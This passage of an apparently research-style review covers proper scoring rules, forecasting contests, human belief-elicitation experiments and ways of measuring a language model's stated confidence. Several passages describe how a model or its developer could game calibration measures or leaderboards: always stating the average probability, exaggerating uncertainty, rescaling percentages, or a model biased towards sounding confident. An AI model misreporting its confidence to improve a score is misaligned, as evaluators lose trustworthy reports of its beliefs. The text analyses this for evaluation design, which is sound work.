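Hartline and colleagues also designed a measure that truthful reports minimize. It splits the reports at a cut-off, adds up the differences between report and outcome on each side, squares the two totals, and averages the result over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. When outcomes are independent, the variance of a total is the sum of the individual outcomes' variances, however the evaluator groups the questions. The expected error therefore has one part that the reports can't affect and another that is zero for truthful reports, much like the expected Brier score.

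However, a model that knows the exact mix of questions can also reduce the second part to zero by always stating the average probability. Truthful reporting is the single best strategy only when the questions are a random sample from a larger pool. Even a truthful calibration measure therefore does little to reward discrimination.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) describes another way forecasters can improve their record if they learn the outcomes as they go. If too many of their 70% claims have come true, they can lower that proportion by assigning 70% to an unlikely event. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that U-Calibration, a measure meant to protect people who act on forecasts, gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. A language model could use the first method only if the evaluator revealed the answers during the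 test, but it could exaggerate its uncertainty on any question.

### When only first place counts

A strictly proper rule can also fail to elicit the reporter's belief if the reporter cares about rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters competing for one prize, which goes to the better score. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report truthfully, the first forecaster wins only when the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. By reporting 95% instead, this forecaster would win whenever the event happens, which raises the chance to 80%, even though the expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18.

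Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data science platform Kaggle, described modelling both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searching for the entry with the highest chance of winning a prize. People who argue against disclosure worry about this kind of search, and Landgraf carried it out under an openly stated scoring system.

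Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the problem doesn't always fade as the number of events grows, though forecasters have long assumed it does. They showed that a clear leader can gain by sounding less certain. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If the informed forecaster reports r for every event, they beat the rivals under the Brier score when the share of events that happen is above (r + 0.5)/2. Reporting the true 90% therefore wins if more than 70% of the events happen, while reporting 70% wins if more than 60% do.

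In a contest of 12 events, the cautious report raises the chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%, although it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. Monroe and colleagues compare the leader to a sports team that slows the game to protect its lead, while a team that is behind tries long shots. In their example, the incentive becomes very weak as the number of events grows but never quite disappears. At 100 events, both reports win more than 99.999% of the time.

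They also found that two rivals will report almost truthfully if each thinks the contest is close and is uncertain about the other's reports. They expect exaggeration to return with more than two strong contestants, because each has to beat the best of the others.

A leaderboard of language models becomes a contest of this kind if readers look only at the ranking. The developer has the clearest motive to exaggerate, and can do so by training the model to state more extreme percentages or by rescaling its percentages afterwards. Leaving the formula out of the prompt doesn't prevent either. A long test helps more because luck has less influence on the ranking. Publishing the scores with their margins of error also helps more. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard during a competition, so they don't know how far ahead or behind they are.

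Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that chooses its winner deterministically can always make truthful reporting strictly best. Each set of outcomes has finitely many possible winners, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some changes in a report don't change who wins. Their solution is a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on the gap between their score and the average of the others' scores.

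With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning a lottery is one half plus half the amount by which their score exceeds the other's, where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. The 80% forecaster would have a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting truthfully and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%. These odds are so close to even that a single lottery is a poor way to find the better forecaster. The designers therefore hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins most often. With enough independent events, this picks the most accurate forecaster almost every time.

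A contest can also find the best forecaster without collecting true beliefs. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the ordinary format does this when there are many events. That may be enough for someone hiring a forecaster, but an evaluator measuring a model's uncertainty needs truthful reports.

### Risk, bonuses and side bets

Economists usually pay participants according to a proper scoring rule, but a participant may not prefer the report with the highest average payment. Suppose a participant receives 1 minus the Brier score and values money by its square root, so that each additional unit matters less than the one before. At a belief of 0.8, the truthful report pays 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The participant would prefer to report about 0.74, which pays 0.93 or 0.45, because this raises the lower payment while reducing the average by less than 0.004.

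Armantier and Treich (2010) proved in *Eliciting Beliefs* that anyone who dislikes risk will report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe under all the standard proper scoring rules. Smaller payments can reduce or increase this bias, depending on how the person's attitude to risk changes with the amounts involved.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, found that participants tended to report their true beliefs under a Brier-type rule, and that they also judged well for a flat fee. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, later asked 93 participants about events with known probabilities from 5% to 100%. Participants reported exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from truthful reports. Ordinary risk aversion would move reports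 part of the way towards 50%, but it wouldn't produce a cluster at exactly 50%. Strong loss aversion could, because 50% is the only report that pays the same whether or not the event happens.

Offerman and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how each person's reports differed from known probabilities. If someone reports 74% when the chance is 80%, the experimenter can read a later 74% from that person as a belief of 80%. Their instructions to participants included the example of whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861, a question for which the experimenter has no objective probability. The correction can't recover a belief if a person reports 50% for a range of beliefs.

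Armantier and Treich tested the effects of larger payments and outside interests on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in 2009. Each participant considered 30 events with probabilities from 3% to 90%, all based on the roll of two ten-sided dice. For each event, the participant chose one of 149 rows in a table. Each row listed the payment if the event happened and the payment if it didn't. The payments followed a proper rule, and the experimenters converted the chosen row back into a probability.

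| Condition | What changed | Effect on reports |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Payments of up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9 | Pulled towards 50% |
| High pay | Payments ten times as large | Pulled further towards 50% |
| Hypothetical pay | The high payments were imaginary, and everyone received a flat fee | Less biased than in the control, but noisier |
| Bonus | An extra 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened | Lower for likely events, especially with the larger bonus |
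| Side bet | 2,000 francs that participants could bet on the event, at double or quadruple the stake | Lower for likely events, especially at the higher return |

The top payment in the high-pay condition was slightly more than a month's starting salary for a graduate. Participants had a strong reason to take the task seriously, but their reports were further from the true probabilities than when the payments were a tenth as large.

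A bonus paid if the event happens affects the reports of people who dislike risk, because they need extra money less in that case. Reporting a lower probability shifts some of their payment to the case where they get no bonus. If the participant with the square-root preference would also receive a bonus of 1 when the event happens, their best report at a belief of 0.8 would drop from about 0.74 to about 0.68. Participants in Ouagadougou changed their reports in the direction the theory predicted, but by a smaller amount.

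When someone can also bet on the event, their best report may not depend on their belief. Raising a report from q lowers the payment if the event doesn't happen and raises it if the event does, with a gain of (1 − q)/q francs for each franc given up. A bet that wins k francs for each franc staked makes the same trade at a rate of k. Someone who uses both will adjust the report until the two rates are equal, at q = 1/(1 + k). If the bet pays even money, the best report is therefore 50% over a range of beliefs, and the belief affects only the size of the bet. Participants didn't follow this prediction exactly, but they bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them.

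Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in the laboratory in *Belief elicitation in experiments*. They concluded that hedging isn't a major problem unless the opportunity for it is very prominent. Many participants did hedge when the opportunity was easy to see and worth taking. Experimenters can remove the opportunity by paying at random for either the prediction or the other decision, so that participants can't use one to insure the other. They can also address risk aversion by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, as a binarized scoring rule does.

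Some of the bias in Ouagadougou was not a calculated response to the payments, and may have arisen because some participants were unsure of the odds. Reports were least accurate when participants had to work out the probability of a sum of two dice, and most accurate when the dice formed a number from 1 to 100. The probabilities and payments were the same in both cases, so standard theory predicts no difference. Reports also leaned towards 50% when the payments were imaginary.

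### How much of the argument remains

A supporter of disclosure can reply that the rule or the stakes are at fault in all these cases. The experiment in Ouagadougou can't settle whether secrecy would have helped, because participants saw the payment table in every condition. It shows how people respond to a known rule when they have various reasons to misreport their beliefs.

The reply works for absolute error, since the evaluator can switch to the Brier score without losing anything. It is less convincing for calibration error, which is a useful description of a model's beliefs if the model reports them honestly and the test is long enough, but not if the model makes its reports more uniform to lower the error. Keeping the scoring rule secret can help prevent this. But the evaluator can get most of the same protection by telling the model that the Brier score will decide its result, then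 calculating the calibration error afterwards. This works as long as nobody rewards a low calibration error. If developers compete on calibration error, the Brier score named in the prompt is no longer the rule that matters.

Hiding the scoring rule from someone who gains from a particular forecast only keeps them from calculating the exact best report. They can still lean in the direction that benefits them. A language model may or may not have such an interest, but even a slight one would shift its report. Suppose training has left a model with a preference for sounding confident, worth 0.1 times the stated probability on the same scale as the Brier score. If q is its belief and r is its report, the model does best by minimizing (r − q)² − 0.1r, which gives r = q + 0.05. At a belief of 0.7 it would report 0.75. The Brier score can't prevent this, because very small departures from the belief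 barely worsen the expected score.

In this example, though, the disclosed rule limits the exaggeration. If the model gave the Brier score twice as much weight, it would report 0.725. If it gave the score no weight, or had no indication that it was being scored, only whatever honesty it had learned would keep it from claiming certainty. Disclosing a proper rule can therefore bring a report closer to the belief when the reporter has other motives, provided that it gives the score some weight.

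The argument is stronger for a reporter who would have stated its belief anyway. Under a strictly proper rule, such a reporter can't improve its expected score by searching for a better report, and it could end up with a worse one. If it misreads the formula, or assumes that a scored forecast should sound bold, it may replace an honest 70% with 90%. That would worsen its expected Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.25, so the reporter might see many results before noticing the mistake.

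## What people report when they are told the incentives

Economists have tested whether people stop reporting the truth when they learn how the payment works. They gave people a probability, asked them to report it, and varied how much they told them about the incentives. Most of these experiments used the binarized scoring rule, under which a more accurate report gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize.

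### Paying in chances of a prize

Economists long blamed risk aversion for the pull of reports towards 50%, as reviews by Schlag and colleagues and by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) recount. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a payment under which attitude to risk should not matter:

1. The participant states a probability that an event will happen.
2. The experimenter finds out whether it happened and works out the squared error, which is the Brier score of the report.
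3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The participant wins the prize if the squared error is below that number, and otherwise gets nothing or a smaller prize.

A report of 80% has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens. The random number is above 0.04 with a chance of 0.96, so that is the participant's chance of winning. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.64 and the chance of winning is 0.36. A participant who believes the event has an 80% chance faces these choices:

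| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance at belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column is 1 minus the expected Brier score, so the truthful report is best. Risk attitude doesn't change this, because the participant either wins the prize or gets nothing. Suppose the prize is $8 and the participant values money by its square root. Winning is then worth 2.83 and losing is worth 0, so a report with an 84% chance of winning is worth 0.84 × 2.83, and no other report is worth more. If the participant valued the prize differently, every entry in the column would be multiplied by the same amount and the order would stay the same. Under an ordinary Brier-type payment,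 the same person would do best to report about 74%.

The proof still holds only if the participant combines the chance of the event and the chance of the draw into the overall figure in the last column. Hossain and Okui showed that the rule also works for many people who depart from standard theory, provided they prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. The rule fails if the participant has a personal stake in the event.

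Earlier evidence was discouraging. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had found in 1999 that people behaved less like risk-neutral decision-makers when paid in lottery chances than when paid in money. Hossain and Okui's working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), describes a test with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the mix of coloured balls in an urn and stated the probability of a particular draw, once under the binarized rule and once under a Brier-type payment. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the Brier-type payment. Students who had made more cautious choices in a separate task shifted their reports towards 50% under the Brier-type payment, but not under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same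 advantage for the binarized rule when each person faced only one of the rules.

The students in Japan had a sheet showing the payment for each report under both rules. The comparison therefore suggests which rule works better when people can see it, but not whether the students would have done better without the sheet.

### Reporting a number already on the screen

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, ran the missing comparison with 299 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red urn or a blue urn. The screen showed the probability that it had chosen red, for example 8 in 10. The participant then used a slider to state the chance that the urn was red, with an $8 prize at stake under the binarized rule.

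The correct response to this first question was the number on the screen, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, depending on the round. Economists call this number an objective prior because it is a known probability that comes before any further evidence. Danz and colleagues counted any other report as false, even if the participant gave it by mistake. Participants made two more guesses in each round after seeing balls drawn from the urn.

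Five groups played the same game with different information:

| Group | Participants | What the experimenters told or showed them |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 60 | An assurance that the most accurate guess gives the best chance of winning, a verbal account of how the computer awards the prize, the chances of winning beside the slider, and the chance earned after each round |
| Calculator | 59 | All of the above, and a calculator for the overall chance of winning |
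| Feedback | 60 | The assurance, and the chance earned after each round |
| Description | 60 | The assurance and the verbal account |
| No Information | 60 | The assurance only |

In the Information group, the chances of winning shown beside the slider changed as the participant moved it. At 30%, for instance, they were 51% if the urn was red and 91% if it was blue.

The false-report rates were as follows, with the last two columns showing the share of all reports at priors other than 50% that moved in each direction:

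| Group | All priors | Prior of 50% | Other priors | Moved towards 50% | Moved towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
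| No Information | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

The remaining false reports were on the opposite side of 50% from the true number. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's 2020 working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, had already reported that participants with full information had error rates above 40%, and that only 15% of them gave the true number every time. The published article adds that 50% of the No Information group gave the true number every time.

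When the true prior was 50%, showing the numbers beside the slider made almost no difference. At the other priors, it raised the false-report rate from 20.3% to 52.8%, and most of the increase came from reports that moved towards 50%. False reports in the Information group differed from the truth by an average of 17 percentage points, so most were not near misses.

In their online appendices (2022), Danz and colleagues estimated that, with full information, the average report moved 29% of the way to the centre when the prior was 20% or 80%, and 15% when it was 30% or 70%. The average report was therefore about 71% for an 80% chance and about 67% for a 70% chance. In the No Information group, the estimated movement was 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

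### Why the numbers pulled reports towards 50%

When an event is 80% likely, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the event happens and raises it by 15 if it doesn't. This trade looks attractive to anyone who forgets that the event is four times as likely to happen as not. The loss is also small, because the overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point. That is worth 8 cents if the computer selects the decision for payment, which it did for one decision in 15.

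In their slides *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Ohio State University economists Healy and Kagel explain that every strictly proper rule has this lopsided shape. If a participant's belief is 80%, reporting 80% is best only if a tiny reduction gains four times as much in the unlikely case as it loses in the likely one. Otherwise, the participant could improve their overall chance of winning by changing the report. An experimenter therefore can't remove the temptation to lower the report by switching to another strictly proper rule, although presenting the rule differently may make the temptation less visible.

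Comments from participants in Danz and colleagues' study suggest at least two reasons for misreporting. One participant thought that a 75% chance with either urn offered "my best chance of making the most money", which is a mistake unless the prior is 50%. Another disliked risk and hedged by choosing 50%, which made the chance of winning the same for both urns. That person may have preferred a certain 75% chance to a mixture of 96% and 36%, even after working out that the mixture averaged 84%. However, measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

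The calculator helped separate the two explanations. It let participants enter a belief and see the overall chance of winning for any report, as in the last column of the first table. With it, reports no longer moved towards 50% more often than towards the nearer extreme. But 39.8% of reports at priors other than 50% were still false, about twice the rate in the No Information group. Danz and colleagues attributed roughly a quarter of the Information group's false reports at these priors to trouble combining the chances, 38% to the task itself, because that share remained when participants weren't given the numbers, and the other 37% to another feature of the incentives. The calculator mainly helped people who scored well on a short test of reflective reasoning.

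Participants in the Feedback group began with the same instructions as the No Information group, but after every round they saw what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their false-report rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two (p = 0.003). The same people became less truthful as they learned more about the incentives, which strengthens the case that this information caused the change.

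Danz and colleagues also read the Feedback results as a growing bias towards the centre, but the table supports this less well. Between the first and last rounds, false reports towards 50% rose by about 6 percentage points, while those towards the nearer extreme rose by 12. This may be because participants saw only the chance they had earned with the urn the computer had chosen. When they had leaned towards the likelier urn and it was the one chosen, they could conclude that a bolder report would have earned them a higher chance. Participants could therefore learn a different mistake from this feedback than from seeing both chances.

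Part of the baseline error may come from the slider, which makes it easy to miss the intended number by a point or two. When Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to 5 percentage points, the false-report rate fell to 31.2% in the Information group and 16.2% in the No Information group. The difference between the groups narrowed from 20 points to 15, so small slips explain only a minor part of the gap.

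### What the most truthful group knew

The name "No Information" is misleading, because participants in that group knew that they could win $8 and that their chance depended on their report. The experimenters also told them that the payment was designed to give the most accurate guess the largest chance of winning. Participants could ask for the exact rule at the end of the session, and one of the 60 did.

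Every group received the assurance, so the experiment compares the assurance alone with the assurance plus other information. It doesn't show how people would report with neither. Because the assurance was true, the experiment also doesn't support giving people a false account of the scoring.

The Description group received the assurance and an exact account of how the computer awarded the prize, but not the calculated chances of winning. The computer draws two random numbers. If the urn is red, the participant wins when the report is above the smaller number. If the urn is blue, the participant wins when the report is below the larger one. If the report is 80% and the urn is red, for example, the participant loses only when both numbers are above 0.8. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the participant wins 96% of the time. This procedure gives the same chances as the squared-error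 version.

A participant could derive every figure in the first table from this account, yet the Description group's false-report rate was 24.5%, not significantly different from the No Information group's 21.7%. Displaying the payoffs, rather than revealing the rule, seems to have caused the damage in the Information group. But Danz and colleagues doubt that people in the Description group understood the incentives. Someone who did work out the payoffs might have faced the same temptation as the Information group.

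In the Information group, 80% of participants said they understood how the experimenters would calculate their pay, compared with 72% of the No Information group. But 70% of the Information group said they had always given their most accurate guess, compared with 85% of the No Information group.

Withholding the numbers produced the most accurate reports, but Danz and colleagues were uncomfortable with it as a remedy. They called a fully hidden mechanism "jarring" for a field that uses incentives to motivate choices. If a scoring rule works best when people can't see what it pays, its incentives can't be what makes them truthful. The reports in the No Information group more plausibly reflect the assurance, ordinary honesty or the ease of copying a number from the screen.

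### Incentive compatible in theory and in behaviour

A rule is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is the best choice in theory. Danz and colleagues argued that a rule should also be behaviourally incentive compatible, meaning that the people who face it do report truthfully. They proposed two conditions that any such rule should meet:

- Information about the incentives makes people report more truthfully.
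- When people choose directly among the incentives, most choose the one that the theory says is best.

Danz and colleagues called these conditions weak because a rule could meet both and still leave many people misreporting. The comparison between the groups shows that the binarized rule fails the condition about information. To test the condition about direct choice, they removed the question about beliefs and showed 162 other participants 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red ticket and one blue. One pair, for instance, offered a 99% chance of winning if the red ticket counted and 19% if the blue one did, and another offered 75% either way. Participants knew the chance that the red ticket would count, either 20% or 30%, and chose the pair they preferred.

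The payoffs were the same as in the main experiment, but participants did not state a belief or receive advice about the best choice. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% of participants chose a pair closer to equal chances than the best one, and 19.8% chose one further from equal chances, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When the chance was 30%, the corresponding shares were 38.3% and 18.5%, so at most 43% chose the best pair.

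This test rules out confusion about what the experimenter wanted to know, because participants had no belief to report. It can't distinguish people who miscalculated from people who wanted similar chances on both tickets. The difference may not matter to an experimenter interpreting a report of 60%, since either reason would make the report differ from the belief.

Danz and colleagues also found the problem outside the binarized rule when they repeated the comparison online for a Brier-type payment, with 60 participants in each group. Telling participants about the incentives raised the false-report rate from 25.6% to 39.2%. People's attitudes to risk again didn't predict their reports, although risk aversion could in principle explain a shift towards the centre under this payment. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded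 that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs all fail in practice, and that their incentives discourage truthful reporting.

### When the experimenter doesn't know the belief

False reports are easy to detect when the correct answer is on the screen, but evaluators rarely need people to repeat a number they have just seen. Incentives might be more useful when forming a belief takes effort. The later guesses in each round offer some evidence, because participants had to update the prior after seeing balls from the chosen urn. Few participants in any group updated it exactly right, so Danz and colleagues looked at patterns of error. When the correct answer was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, the Information group reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% in the No Information group.

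Such reports affect discrimination as well as calibration, because if some people change their answers to 50% and others don't, a strong belief can look weaker than a mild one.

Danz and colleagues also examined beliefs that nobody could check against a known probability. They repeated a 2007 experiment in which Niederle and Vesterlund found that men were more willing than women to enter a competition, partly because they were more confident. In the new version, 147 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, added two-digit numbers. They could take 50 cents for each correct answer or enter a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 for each. Afterwards, they stated their chances of having ranked first, second, third and fourth. All the students received the assurance about truthful reporting, but only one group saw the chances of winning for each possible report.

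When participants weren't told the numbers, men rated their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points higher than equally performing women did. When they were told, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Confidence also explained less of the gender gap in tournament entry when participants were told the numbers. Without the numbers, adjusting for confidence reduced that gap from 26 points to 15. With them, the gap was 36 points before the adjustment and 38 after.

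An economist who used only the version with full information could have concluded that confidence played no part in the gap. However, the samples were small, with 74 people in one analysis and 68 in the other. The two confidence gaps differed by 11 points, but Danz and colleagues' standard errors imply a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The study illustrates how disclosure might mislead a researcher, but it is weaker evidence than the urn experiment that disclosure changes reports.

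The practice was common at the time. Of the studies Danz and colleagues reviewed that used the binarized rule, 70% gave participants some numerical information about the incentives, and 62% gave at least two examples. Two examples are enough for participants to see that reporting closer to 50% raises their chance of winning if the less likely outcome occurs.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the data from Pittsburgh and confirmed the bias towards the centre, which survived further checks. This supports the original calculations but doesn't show whether new participants would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new test in which 140 people would predict UK National Lottery results, but only eight took part.

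Healy and Kagel's experiments are the main challenge to the Pittsburgh results. They compared the binarized rule with both a simpler mechanism, called a price list, and a version that left out the incentive details but kept the assurance everyone else saw. When the true probability was 60%, 96.6% of participants reported it correctly under the binarized rule with full details, compared with 92.1% of those without details. For a coin flip, the figures were 84.8% and 93.7%. Misreporting was much rarer than in Pittsburgh, and withholding the details gave no consistent advantage.

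Participants also answered questions in pairs and discussed their answers in a chat window, which gave Healy and Kagel another way to look for deliberate misreporting. Under the binarized rule, 8 of 61 pairs at least once gave an answer that differed from a belief they had stated in the chat. Under the price list, 3 of 61 did, and none of the 31 pairs without incentive details did. One pair thought 90% was right for a question about students' knowledge of Australia's capital, but moved to 100% because the on-screen calculator seemed to give it the highest chance of winning. Opponents of disclosure fear this behaviour, but it was uncommon, and Healy and Kagel attributed most errors to confusion.

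They also tried a rule that rewarded misreporting. If the event happened, the chance of winning the prize equaled the stated probability. If it didn't, the chance was 100% minus the stated probability. Someone who believed the event was 60% likely could raise their overall chance of winning from 52% to 60% by reporting 100% instead of 60%. Even so, 89.8% of individuals and all 30 pairs reported 60%. If people report truthfully even when misreporting would improve their chance of winning, their truthfulness under a proper rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it.

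The two laboratories may have found different results because their screens differed. In Pittsburgh, participants moved a slider while the chances of winning changed beneath it, and the true probability was in small type. In Ohio, participants typed a number. Healy and Kagel also ran a version on Prolific, an online platform, with about 100 people in each of five groups. They concluded that the effect is sensitive to the interface, but asked readers not to say that the Pittsburgh result had failed to replicate, because they had changed too many things at once.

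### Simpler mechanisms and unpaid reports

The price list replaces the formula with a series of choices. Each row offers either the prize if the event happens or the prize with a fixed chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The participant states the percentage at which they would switch from the event to the fixed chance, and the experimenter pays for one row picked at random by a computer. If someone believes the event has an 80% chance but says 70%, and the computer picks the 75% row, they get a 75% chance of the prize instead of the bet on the event, which they preferred. Stating their true belief gives participants the option they prefer in every row.

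Participants can see this without averaging the chances over the rows, so truthful reporting is easier to explain. But the penalty for a misreport is smaller. A 10-point error lowers the overall chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with a full point under the binarized rule.

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, an older version of the price list, creates the same incentives without displaying the list. It draws the fixed chance at random and compares it with the reported probability. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing these incentives increased false reports too, and attributed the increase to misunderstanding. Participants spent the same amount of time on the task whether or not they were told the incentives, so a change in effort is an unlikely explanation.

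Changing how a mechanism is presented can improve accuracy even when the incentives stay the same. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared a version in which participants state a probability with one that uses a clock. The clock version gave more accurate beliefs when enough participants were naive about the mechanism, partly because more people used the best strategy.

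Experimenters can also pay a flat fee and ask for a probability. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paying for accuracy produced better reports than a flat fee did. Two newer online studies give less reason to pay for accuracy. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon compared a flat fee with the binarized rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. When participants reported probabilities that the experimenters had given them, average accuracy was the same under all three, and participants took the least time under the flat fee.

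In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found larger errors under the binarized rule than with no payment for accuracy. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also reduced accuracy, but by less. Skill with probabilities reduced people's errors under that mechanism but not under the binarized rule. These studies vary the payment and the amount of explanation together, so they can't show which one reduces accuracy. They do show that the benefit of a theoretically correct incentive can be too small to justify the effort of understanding it.

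The two laboratories agree more in their practical advice than in their results. Healy and Kagel recommend using a price list, putting the details in the opening instructions and not on the decision screen, and assuring participants that telling the truth gives the highest expected earnings. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy adds that the explanation can go in an optional pop-up window. Danz and colleagues' Description group had much the same setup, in which participants were given the rule at the start and saw no payoffs beside the slider.

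Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision where the experimenter doesn't need it. To learn whether a person thinks an event has more than a 30% chance, the experimenter can ask only that and attach a larger penalty to choosing the wrong side. The penalty is then large enough for people to notice, unlike that for a 10-point shift on a slider, which lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point.

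## Whether a model's stated probability is its belief

Danz and colleagues could count false reports because the true probability was on the screen, but an evaluator has no such number for a language model's belief about the opening of the Suez Canal. If a model states 70% under one prompt and 80% under another that names the Brier score, the evaluator needs a separate measure of the model's belief to tell which report, if either, matches it.

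Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean this literally. They think it plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They warn that even if models have them, the usual techniques may measure something else. This matters in practice because evaluators use several techniques, which often give different numbers for the same answer.

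### Four ways to measure confidence

| Measure | How the evaluator gets it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer | It depends on the wording as well as the claim |
| P(True) | Shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of "true" | It depends on how the prompt presents the answer |
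| Stated confidence | Asks the model to write a percentage | The model can write any number |
| Decision-implied belief | Offers choices in which the best option depends on the probability | The evaluator must know or assume what the model values |

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. But this is the probability that a word comes next, not that a claim is true. If a model is certain that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, but is equally likely to begin its answer with "1869" or "In", it gives each word a probability of only 0.5.

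P(True) avoids this problem because the word "true" is the same however the answer is phrased. But it can depend on who is said to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's, and found that models were more confident when it was presented as their own, although the evidence for an answer such as a date doesn't depend on who gave it.

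P(True) and stated confidence can also differ widely on the same questions. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on general knowledge, academic questions and school mathematics. The average calibration error was 0.311 for the percentages the models wrote out and 0.218 for P(True), the probability a model gave to "yes" when asked to judge its own answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two errors were 0.534 and 0.277. If P(True) is the model's belief, the written percentages misstate it, but better calibration doesn't establish which number, if either, is the belief.

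A model may also be unable to report its token probabilities when asked. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructing models to base their stated confidence on those probabilities did not significantly strengthen the link between the two. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that token confidence depends on how researchers combine the probabilities of separate tokens.

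The remaining measure infers a belief from choices. A model decides whether to act on a claim at each of several probability thresholds, where acting is worthwhile only if the claim's probability is above the threshold. If it acts at every threshold up to 0.6 and declines from 0.7 upwards, its choices imply a belief between 0.6 and 0.7. If it declines at 0.6 but acts at 0.7, no single belief explains its choices.

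*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method alongside a prompt that asked for a probability under a proper scoring rule. The method relies on the result, described earlier, that the Brier score adds up the losses from all thresholds. The table shows how often each model's choices had a single switching point, as the number of features it had to weigh rose from zero to five:

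| Model | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85% | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 94% | 88% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71% | 59% | 45% | 45% |

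The evaluator can nearly always find a probability that fits the strongest models' choices. Once Qwen 3.6 had three features to weigh, usually no probability fit its choices, so they implied no belief that its stated confidence could match.

### Standards for calling a number a belief

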